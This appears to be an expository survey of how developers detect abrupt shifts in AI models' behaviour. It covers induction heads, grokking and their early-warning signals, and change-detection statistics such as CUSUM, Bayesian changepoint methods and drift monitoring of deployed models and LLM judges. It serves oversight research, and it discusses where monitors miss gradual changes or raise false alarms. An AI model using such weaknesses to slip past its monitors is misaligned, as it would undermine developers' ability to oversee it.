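# Detecting abrupt shifts in the behaviour of AI models, in training and in use

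## What counts as an abrupt shift

An abrupt shift in an AI model is a large change in its behaviour or internal structure over a small change in training time, model scale or time in use. A language model may go from ignoring repeated text to copying it within a short stretch of training. A chatbot may answer differently the day after an update. Such changes matter for safety because developers mostly judge a model by testing it at intervals, and a test from before a shift gives little assurance about the model after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, adds that abrupt shifts weaken the forecasts developers make from smaller models.

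### How a model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. In one training step, or update, the training software computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. Developers periodically save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint.

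Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Deployment is the release of the model for use. The developer may still replace the model or change its instructions after that.

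### Three axes

A shift during training is a change in a single model, and the evidence for it is a series of checkpoints from one run.

Shifts with model scale are different because no single model changes. Researchers compare separate, finished models of different sizes and find that a larger one can do something the smaller ones could not. Some of these jumps come from how researchers score the task. If the models have one billion and ten billion parameters, researchers can't tell from these two alone at what size the ability appeared or how steeply it rose.

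The third axis is time in deployment. Behaviour may shift because the developer changes the parameters by releasing a new version, or because a long conversation or new instructions affect the model while its parameters stay fixed. People outside the company often have no access to checkpoints and get no notice of updates, so they can study only the system's answers.

Whatever a change is plotted against, how abrupt it looks depends partly on the scale of the axis. A rise that spans a tenfold increase in computing power looks like a step on a logarithmic axis and a long slope on a linear one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by reporting a transition in a small model that is visible in linear training time, whereas earlier work had found transitions after putting training compute on a logarithmic scale.

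### Phase transitions, strict and loose

Researchers often call these events phase transitions, a term from physics. When water freezes, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being varied. The order parameter is a number that takes clearly different values on the two sides of the transition, such as a measure of how regularly the molecules are arranged. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, because two competing states become equally favourable and the system switches from one to the other. In a second-order transition it grows continuously from zero, starting at a definite point, and fluctuations become very large near that point. A crossover is a change from one regime to another with no such point.

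Strictly, a phase transition becomes perfectly sharp only in a limit, usually that of an infinitely large system. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, applies a similar test to machine learning. The change should sharpen as the network, the data or the computing power grows, so a steep curve is not enough. It also asks for an order parameter (a quantity that tracks the transition) other than the score that needs explaining, because a jump in test accuracy alone may come from the test rather than the model.

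Most papers use the term far more loosely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses it for any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest, and Barez and colleagues also define it broadly.

A few studies meet the stricter standard, or try to. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, on the task of copying the previous token. Their control parameter is the number of training sequences. Their order parameters measure how evenly the layer spreads its attention and how strongly it focuses on the token it should copy. With softmax attention, the kind in standard language models, theory predicted a first-order transition, a jump from even attention to copying at about 300 sequences,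 and the networks they trained also jumped there. With linear attention, a simplified variant, the layer went through a second-order transition to even attention, then a gradual crossover to copying. They trained separate networks for each amount of data, so these results do not describe the course of a single training run.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental test for a strict transition in grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The researchers trained networks to add modulo a prime number p, treating p as the size of the system and the share of all possible sums in the training data as the control parameter. As p grew, the change in the networks' internal activity became steeper. Curves for different sizes crossed at roughly the same training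 share, about 0.4, and the differences between runs kept growing with size, whereas in a crossover they would have levelled off. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the transition was first- or second-order.

Both cases are small and artificial. For realistic language models, a standing objection is that researchers have shown only S-shaped curves, which are flat, then steep, then flat again. Such a curve can arise when several parts of a network are useful only together, without the switch between competing states that physics requires for a phase transition. A phase in physics is also a property of a whole distribution of states, while a training run is one path through the space of parameters. This is a fair objection to the term "phase transition", but a detector only has to detect a large change in behaviour or structure over a short time, which it can do whether or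 not the term applies.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt shift in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. An attention layer contains many small units called attention heads, each of which carries information forward from earlier tokens. If the text so far is A B C A B, an induction head leads the model to predict C, because C followed B last time.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, so the representation of C now records that C follows B. When the model reaches the second B, the other head attends to the token recorded as following B, which is C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences that were not in the model's training data.

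Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. To measure how well a model uses what it has just read, they took the loss on the 500th token of a passage, subtracted the loss on the 50th, and averaged over many passages. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context, and the size of the gap measures how much that context helps. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It widened to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and then stayed there, with similar values for models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. The total loss showed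 only a small bump, though this was the only place where the curve stopped flattening steadily.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in models' use of context or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In an ordinary model, each position has a "key", a label by which later positions can find it. In the altered "smeared key" model, each key is blended with the key of the previous position, in proportions that the model learns. This builds in the first half of the induction-head mechanism. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never gain much from long context, did so, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. In small models, removing the induction heads after training also eliminated much of the benefit of context.

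The case is weaker for the large models, because the researchers examined them at only 15 points in time and did not remove any heads. Some other development, such as a general ability to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

### Sudden gains under a smooth loss

Induction visibly affected the total loss because so much text repeats itself, but most skills are narrower. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls by 2 nats, the average falls by 0.002 nats, which is easy to miss in the noise. Hundreds of such drops at different times add up to a smooth downward curve. Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Olsson and colleagues looked at single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel and found that the model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at "Mrs Potter",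 because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley".

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives an example from grammar learning. In one altered training run, the model's grasp of word sequences improved in a series of sudden jumps, first for long contexts and then for shorter ones, while the overall loss on held-out text fell gradually.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, built a method for finding such events without naming the skill beforehand. They identify the directions in parameter space where the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints. For each example, they calculate how much movement along each direction changed the loss, and they group examples whose resulting curves bend at the same time. They tested the method on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their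 ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit but not the skill of carrying a one. Only 51 per cent of the examples in the best group for carrying involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent using the new method. About 36 per cent of the new method's groups showed a breakthrough after the total loss had stopped changing, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

On a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical constructions, although the researchers decided the labels partly by hand. Calculating curvature takes a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on small models. Still, the results show that a flat loss curve is poor evidence that nothing in the model is changing.

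### A sharp total from gradual parts

The reverse also occurs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models to label images from a pair of examples. Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent while the models guessed between the two labels on offer, then rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent as induction heads formed. To find out why, the researchers "clamped" parts of the mechanism, fixing them in working order from the start of training and letting the model learn only the rest.

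Three parts mattered: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current item to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. When the model had only the copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau, and it did much the same when only the matching remained.

A toy calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a network's success depends on the product of three numbers, a × b × c, each of which should grow to 1. The pressure on a to grow is then proportional to b × c, which is 0.01 when b and c are both 0.1, and 1 when both have reached 1. All three therefore grow slowly while they are small, but each speeds up the others as it grows, and the product then rises sharply. If b and c are held at 1 from the start, a rises immediately, fastest at first and then more slowly.

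Singh and colleagues saw gradual learning when the other parts were already in place. In an ordinary run no part has that help, and all of them may stay almost still until shortly before the jump, so tracking them would not necessarily give early warning. The experiment does show that a steep curve need not mean that any single component works by a sudden switch. It also explains some differences in timing, because more image classes slowed the matching, more labels slowed the copying, and either was enough to delay the jump.

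### Afterwards, as it happens, or in advance

Nearly all the results so far are retrospective, meaning that the researchers had data from the complete run. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, fit straight segments to the whole curve and take the first bend as the point when induction heads form. Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the moment of greatest acceleration, which they can identify only by comparing it with all later points. Even retrospective work needs checkpoints from the right period. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo, an open family of language models, was saved after 4 billion tokens of training, by which time the induction heads had probably formed.

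Detecting a shift as it happens is harder, because the detector must distinguish a real shift from noise using only the measurements so far. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but increases the detection delay, and training or deployment continues in the meantime.

A forecast has to come before the shift, and the interval between the two is its lead time. A forecast can be made without a signal from inside the model. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appear after close to 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 training tokens, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. A developer could calculate this point before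 training starts. But the researchers fitted the formula to finished runs, and it covers one mechanism they already knew how to measure.

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive a model's internal early-warning signals by studying the finished mechanism, then measure those signals in checkpoints saved earlier in training. A developer worried about an unknown capability has no finished mechanism to study, so cannot use this method.

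Some shifts may also give no warning. According to Lavie and colleagues, a second-order transition is preceded by growing fluctuations, while the first-order transition in softmax attention has no precursor in any observable quantity. They derived this for one layer and one copying task, and leave open whether the transition remains first-order in a two-layer model with the full induction circuit.

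## How to decide statistically that something has changed

When a shift gives no warning, a monitor can at best report it soon afterwards. The monitor tracks a series of numbers, such as the share of bad answers at each checkpoint or a score for each conversation with a deployed model. These numbers vary even when the model is stable, and the process that produces them may change at some unknown moment. An alarm rule can fail by firing before the change or long after it.

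Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The rise is too small to see on a plot. With one threshold, a standard detector caught it 60 observations later. A lower threshold makes the detector react faster, but it caused a false alarm at observation 112 in the same data.

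Once a training run has finished, analysts can use offline segmentation. They try the possible dividing points and keep those that best split the series into distinct stretches, using data from both sides to locate each boundary. An online detector checks for a change after every observation, so it has many chances to be wrong. Statisticians usually judge it by its average detection delay and by the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The false-alarm rate is one divided by that mean time.

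### The cumulative-sum rule

The simplest online method, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with set limits. It ignores earlier observations, so a long run of slightly bad results may never set it off. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that accumulates evidence, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM rule. The user first specifies how likely each possible observation is before the change and after it. For each new observation, the procedure is then:

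1. Divide the observation's probability after the change by its probability before the change, and take the natural logarithm. This number, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the observation fits the changed state better.
2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total has reached a threshold h, raise the alarm.

Without the reset, months of normal results would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a real change would have to cancel that total before the alarm could fire.

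Suppose a developer marks a model's answers to test prompts as good or bad. Normally 1 per cent are bad, and the developer wants to know if the rate rises to 3 per cent. A bad answer is three times as likely after such a change, so it adds the logarithm of 3, which is 1.099, to a running total. A good answer is slightly less likely (97 per cent against 99), so it subtracts 0.0204, and it takes 54 good answers to cancel one bad one. At the normal rate, bad answers are about 100 prompts apart, and the total usually falls back to zero between them. At 3 per cent they are about 33 prompts apart, and the total climbs by an average of 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132 per prompt.

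The developer sets h at 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, explains that a threshold of log γ guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least γ observations. Here that means at least 10,000 prompts. After a real change, the total takes about 700 prompts (9.21 / 0.0132) to reach the threshold. If the developer runs 200 prompts on each checkpoint, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 50 checkpoints, and the expected delay in detecting a real change is about three and a half checkpoints.

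The figure of 10,000 is only a lower bound. For these two rates, false alarms are more than a million prompts apart on average. A developer who could accept one every 10,000 prompts could lower h to a little over 4 and would then detect the change in under 300 prompts on average. Simulating the rule on unchanged data before choosing the threshold is therefore worthwhile.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the guaranteed time between false alarms. Making the guarantee ten times stricter adds 2.3 to the threshold and about 175 prompts to the delay. The average gain per prompt, 0.0132 here, matters more. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence each observation provides. A test on which the changed model fails more noticeably increases this gain and shortens the delay proportionally.

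In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, no rule has a shorter worst-case average detection delay than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same criterion, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the user knows their distributions before and after the change.

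### A probability for each possible moment

CUSUM only raises an alarm, whereas the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a probability for every possible length of time since the last change. After a checkpoint, for example, it might assign a 70 per cent probability to the last change having happened three checkpoints ago, and most of the rest to no change since training began.

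The user supplies a hazard, the assumed chance of a change at any step. For each possible time of the last change, the algorithm calculates how well the data since then predicted the newest observation, and it shifts probability towards the times whose data predicted it best. It also reserves some probability, set by the hazard, for a change at the current step. The user doesn't need to know the new rate of bad answers in advance, because the algorithm estimates it from the data since each possible change. Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, daily stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters.

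The user still has to decide what probability justifies an alarm. The probabilities depend on the chosen hazard, and the method assumes that observations within each regime are independent.

### Dividing a training run into states

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model to divide training into segments. Such a model assumes that a process moves among a few unseen states, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each state produces its own typical range of measurements. Here the measurements are 14 metrics computed from the parameters at each checkpoint, including the overall size of the weights and how widely they vary. The fitted model labels each checkpoint with a state and produces a "training map" of which states follow which.

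They applied this to 40 runs of a small network learning modular addition, the grokking task from the previous section. The runs took different routes through the map, and some passed through "detour" states, which were associated with slower learning. The time spent in each state accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how long runs took to succeed. However, Hu and colleagues fitted the map after the runs had finished, and say they were not forecasting.

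A boundary between states is also weak evidence of an abrupt shift, because the method can divide a run into states even when learning is smooth. This happened on an image-classification task, where all 40 runs learned smoothly and went through the same states in the same order.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, tried the method on 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in performance. Their sequences of states departed from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. This looks like an early warning, but when the researchers tried to predict final performance from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They also had only two bad runs to learn from.

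Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, used the same approach to compare models trained on the same text in different orders. The models went through the same sequence of states, and the order of the text mainly affected how long they stayed in each one. Hidden Markov models are therefore useful for comparing runs, but nobody has yet shown that they can raise a timely alarm during a run.

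### An unknown change

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that developers should monitor deployed models much as factories monitor production. They would reduce each interaction to a score, estimate how that score normally behaves, and apply an online alarm rule. This position paper reports no experiments, but it explains that the classical assumptions are hard to meet in deployment because users adapt to earlier answers and the model's behaviour may keep changing after the initial shift.

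A developer rarely knows in advance what the changed behaviour will look like. The scores in the worked example are chosen for a rise in the rate of bad answers to 3 per cent. If the rate instead jumps to 10 per cent, the same rule raises an alarm after about 100 prompts. If it rises only to 2 per cent, the average delay is about 2,500 prompts. Below about 1.8 per cent, the good answers outweigh the bad ones on average and the total keeps falling back towards zero, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of bad answers. Detecting a fall in the rate requires a second detector with the signs reversed.

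Xie, Zou and colleagues describe two standard remedies. One recalculates the total for every plausible new rate and uses the highest, and the other takes a weighted average over the rates. Both generally require going back over past data at each step, so practical versions limit how far back they look.

With many measurements at once, specifying the changed state is harder still. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tried to detect the point in a model's answer where it starts to make things up, using 33 measurements per token. Each detector was allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. On average, a CUSUM rule that treated the measurements as independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens to react, while a neural network trained on labelled examples took 11 to 13. These averages cover only the cases that the detectors caught, which were under a third of the total.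 Allowing for the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin also calculates that a perfect detector would need only about 1.3 tokens. That estimate relies on the same bell-curve assumption that made the simple CUSUM rule slow, so it may not reliably show how much detectors can still improve.

### Observations that depend on one another

In the worked example, nine bad answers in a row add 9.9 to the total, enough to set off the alarm even if the total starts at zero. If the answers are independent and the rate is 1 per cent, this almost never happens. But one bad answer in a conversation often leads to another, so a single long conversation could set off the alarm while the overall rate stays at 1 per cent. Similarly, a developer who runs the same 200 prompts on 50 checkpoints gets 10,000 answers but far fewer independent observations, because a model tends to fail on the same prompts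 each time.

In theory, the user can replace each probability in the CUSUM rule with a probability conditional on everything that came before. Xie, Zou and colleagues report that the false-alarm guarantee still holds under certain conditions. Calculating these conditional probabilities requires a statistical model of how each answer depends on the earlier ones, which is hard to write down for a conversation.

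The practical alternative is to measure false alarms directly. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for degenerate text as a model produces it, using a score that depends on the text so far. According to the paper, no theorem covers the finished detector's false alarms, so the detector needs empirical calibration. That calibration holds only under conditions similar to those in the healthy data used for it.

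### A baseline that moves

Metrics are supposed to change during training, so a detector that uses the first thousand steps as its baseline will soon raise an alarm just because the model is learning.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulation of five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another while the correct answers to some questions changed. Alarm limits based on an early period repeatedly flagged ordinary learning, but limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps mostly did not.

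A moving baseline has a different weakness, because a lasting shift eventually fills the window of recent data and becomes the new baseline. The chance of an alarm then falls back to the false-alarm rate, so a detector with a 200-step window has 200 steps to detect the shift. Helm and colleagues show that CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline also moves, although it keeps the evidence it accumulated while the shift was entering the window. Either method can miss a sufficiently gradual change.

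Other runs with the same recipe could also serve as a baseline. At each checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues standardised each metric across the ten runs of each model size, which removed changes common to all the runs. Few developers could afford to train their largest model ten times, but smaller models might serve instead. State maps fitted to models of 31 million parameters or more also identified the two bad runs at 410 million, though maps fitted to the 14-million-parameter models did not do so reliably.

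### Many metrics and many looks

A developer may watch a hundred metrics at once. If each has an independent detector that gives a false alarm every 10,000 prompts on average, the whole set gives one about every 100 prompts. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to set each detector to give false alarms a hundred times less often. In the worked example, this raises the threshold from 9.21 to 13.8 and lengthens the delay by only half, from 700 to about 1,050 prompts.

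Pooling the metrics into one average avoids the correction but can hide the change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild fall in quality on a single topic. A detector that pooled all topics never detected it, but separate detectors for each topic did, with the same number of evaluations. The overall training loss hides changes in narrow skills in the same way.

Checking one metric repeatedly causes a similar problem. A significance test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the analyst looks once. Li repeated such a test on recent data after every new observation, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. The test gave a false alarm on 75 per cent of series in which nothing had changed.

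Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each observation that the scores have shifted. If they have not, the odds give no expected profit, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks. The observations need not be independent, as long as their expected value given the past stays at its normal level. But the gambler may lose much of the stake during a long normal period and then need time to recover it after a change. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* adds a CUSUM-style reset to avoid this, which is one reason its detector loses the guarantee.

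Many developers use a second language model as a judge to score the monitored model's answers, and a silent update to the judge can set off a statistically valid alarm even when the monitored model hasn't changed. To detect changes in the judge, Li had it regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already labelled. Because those answers never change, a shift in their scores points to the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a different version of Google's Gemini, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, which also set off the main alarm, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

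## Grokking and the measurements said to precede it

Even a good alarm rule can't fire before the measurements it monitors start to change. The most thorough research on measurements that change early concerns grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a network of about 290,000 parameters was trained to add modulo 97, where sums wrap around so that 90 + 10 = 3. The network trained on half of all possible sums. Networks like this memorise their training data within hundreds of steps, but accuracy on the unseen half reached 90 per cent only after about 2,900 steps. With a lower learning rate (smaller weight updates) and a few other changes, the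 jump came after about 570,000 steps. During the wait, training accuracy is near perfect and test accuracy stays low, so a developer who sees only those two curves can't tell whether the network is about to generalise or never will.

### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) adds modulo 113 after grokking. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. Adding b turns this angle by a further 2πkb/113, and the sum wraps around at 113 because a full turn leads back to the start.

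The network combines the sines and cosines of these angles through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each possible answer c then gets a score that depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network uses several "key frequencies", and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. Removing the key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it.

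This gave them two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies, and it shows how well the rotation circuit works alone. The excluded loss is the loss after removing the key frequencies, and it shows how well the network manages without the circuit. Memorised answers are spread across all the frequencies, so removing a few barely affects them. Stanford LDR's *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a set of slides on the work, describes how the measures move in three phases:

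1. Memorisation: the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, because the network does not yet use the key frequencies.
2. Circuit formation: the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall as the network shifts to rotation. This happens well before the jump.
3. Clean-up: the excluded loss levels off, the restricted loss keeps falling, and the test loss suddenly drops.

Test accuracy jumps last because the memorised answers add noise that spoils the circuit's output on new sums, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. The jump comes once training has removed enough of that noise.

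Both measures depend on knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a good measure for modular addition is how few frequencies dominate the weights, while a better one for multiplication is how strongly the weights favour sines over cosines or the reverse.

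### Why the network stops relying on memory

The usual explanation involves weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls a circuit efficient if it can give the right answer a high score with small parameters. A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so it needs larger parameters as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit doesn't need larger parameters for a larger dataset, but the network learns it more slowly. Above a critical dataset size, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit.

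The theory correctly predicted two new effects, ungrokking and semi-grokking. In ungrokking, a network that has grokked loses its ability to answer new questions when it trains further on a dataset below the critical size. In semi-grokking, which may occur near the critical size, a network improves late but reaches only moderate test accuracy.

Weight decay isn't essential to grokking, however. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve with equations. One input feature always reveals the correct label but is faint, with strength ε, while hundreds of other features are noise. The model soon fits most of its training examples through chance correlations in the noise. Its weight on the real feature grows along an S-shaped curve, over a time proportional to 1/(εq), where q is the share of the variation in the training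 labels that the noise cannot fit. A faint feature therefore produces a long plateau even without weight decay.

Too much weight decay prevents the jump, because with decay of strength λ the weight on the real feature settles at 1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if that number is negative. When there are almost as many noise features as training examples, the model may learn the real feature long before test accuracy rises, because the noise weights take longer to shrink. In that case, even a direct measurement of the useful mechanism would not show when the jump will come.

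Grokking also depends on model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compared how long small transformers took to learn modular division with how long they took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Memorisation time depended on how much of the model's storage capacity the data filled. By the paper's fitted formula, a model with twice the capacity the data require needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise them, and one with ten times the capacity needs about 37. Small models generalised before they could memorise, and showed no delay in generalising. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, though with a systematic offset.

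Their formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. A developer's small pilot model may therefore learn smoothly where the full-size model would have a long plateau and then a jump.

### Reversing the order of two training steps

A second paper by Xu, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), tests a signal that requires no knowledge of the circuit. To measure this signal, the "commutator defect", the software takes a trial training step on one batch of examples, A, then another on a second batch, B. It returns to the starting parameters and repeats the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the A and B steps taken from the starting point.

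The order of the two steps matters only if the loss is curved, because the first step then changes the gradient for the second. For a small step size η, the gap between the end points is close to η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where g is a batch's gradient and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Xu treats the defect as a measure of curvature, but it also rises if the gradients shrink while the curvature stays the same, because the gap contains one gradient in each term and the divisor contains two.

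Xu took five measurements every 100 to 500 steps and used their median. Each measurement needs four forward and backward passes through the network, so measuring every 100 steps adds about a fifth to the compute used for training if the batches are of normal size. The alarm fires when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three readings.

Xu tried this on two tasks. In SCAN, a network of about 1.5 million parameters was trained on 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, a network of about 150,000 parameters was trained on 50 strings of brackets to give the nesting depth at each position. A run counted as grokked when test accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or more for three evaluations in a row. The alarm came before the jump in all 11 SCAN runs that Xu counted and all 15 Dyck runs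 listed, although the fitted law for Dyck uses only 14. The lead time ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

Xu also intervened in training to see whether the defect helps cause grokking. In the Dyck task, one push to the parameters in the direction of the gap made the jump come earlier, at about 1,500 steps instead of 2,900. Blocking movement outside the main directions of learning delayed it to about 4,500.

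The SCAN interventions are less convincing. Added noise led to a jump at about 8,500 steps, which Xu describes as 32 per cent faster than the fastest normal run. That run took about 9,500 steps, so the difference is only 11 per cent. In Xu's main SCAN experiments, normal runs at the same learning rate were faster than the run with noise, taking 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

In the earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, Xu found that artificially raising the defect did not speed up any of 27 runs. Restricting training to 16 learned directions prevented grokking, but so did restricting it to 16 random ones. The effect of partial restriction differed between the two, delaying the jump by 600 to 800 steps in the learned directions and by less than 50 in random ones. Grokking evidently needs some of the movement that the restriction blocks, but for modular arithmetic, at least, the evidence does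 not show that the defect itself drives the jump.

### How much an early alarm is worth

Xu trained 13 networks on SCAN, and 12 of them grokked. The figure of 11 out of 11 excludes one of those 12, in which the alarm never fired.

The forecast is a bigger problem. For SCAN, Xu's fitted law is

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network groks. Since the exponent is above 1, the predicted lead grows faster than the run, and beyond about 39,000 steps it is longer than the run itself. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000. The law gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. The actual lead was 112,000.

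The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. In all 11 runs, the alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the jump came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. An alarm that always comes near the start will come long before any late jump, whether or not it helps predict the jump.

A developer would have to use the law in reverse, to predict the jump from the alarm. But an alarm at step 1,500 is consistent with a jump at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate set off the alarm at step 1,500 but grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Three Dyck runs with the same learning rate set it off at step 200 but grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

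Runs that never grok can also show a large rise in the defect. Xu's modular-arithmetic experiments included two formulas that the network never learned to generalise. In those runs the defect reached 30 to 50 times its baseline, far above the ten-times threshold. In runs that grokked it reached at least 500 times the baseline, but the two kinds of run could be told apart only in hindsight, because their curves overlapped early in training. Networks trained without weight decay showed a similar rise and did not generalise. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

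The later paper reports no false positives among six control runs, but Xu counts how many of those runs grokked, not how many set off the alarm. The result therefore gives no false-alarm rate. An alarm of this kind could justify saving checkpoints more often, but a developer could not use it to predict whether or when a new ability would appear.

### Entropy, and detectors with false alarms counted

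Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, look at the network's internal activity instead of the loss landscape. They run a fixed set of inputs through the network, record the activations in the layer just before the output, and calculate the share of the variation along each of the layer's d principal directions. If those shares are p₁ to p_d, the normalised spectral entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d. It is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all the directions and 0 when it lies along just one.

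In ten runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy fell below 0.609 every time, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99 per cent. In a layer with 128 dimensions, that value corresponds to an even spread over about 19 of them. Preventing the fall by mixing the activations of different inputs delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. The delay was about 8,300 steps when the researchers also kept the overall size of the parameters on its normal course, which suggests that parameter size does not explain the delay.

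The measure is still weak as a forecast. Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the time remaining, which gave an average lead of 12,370 steps, with a 95 per cent margin of 6,000 either way, but explained only 54 per cent of the variation. The threshold changes with the task, rising to 0.655 for combining permutations, so a developer would not know it in advance for a new task. In a simpler type of network without attention, the entropy collapsed but grokking never followed.

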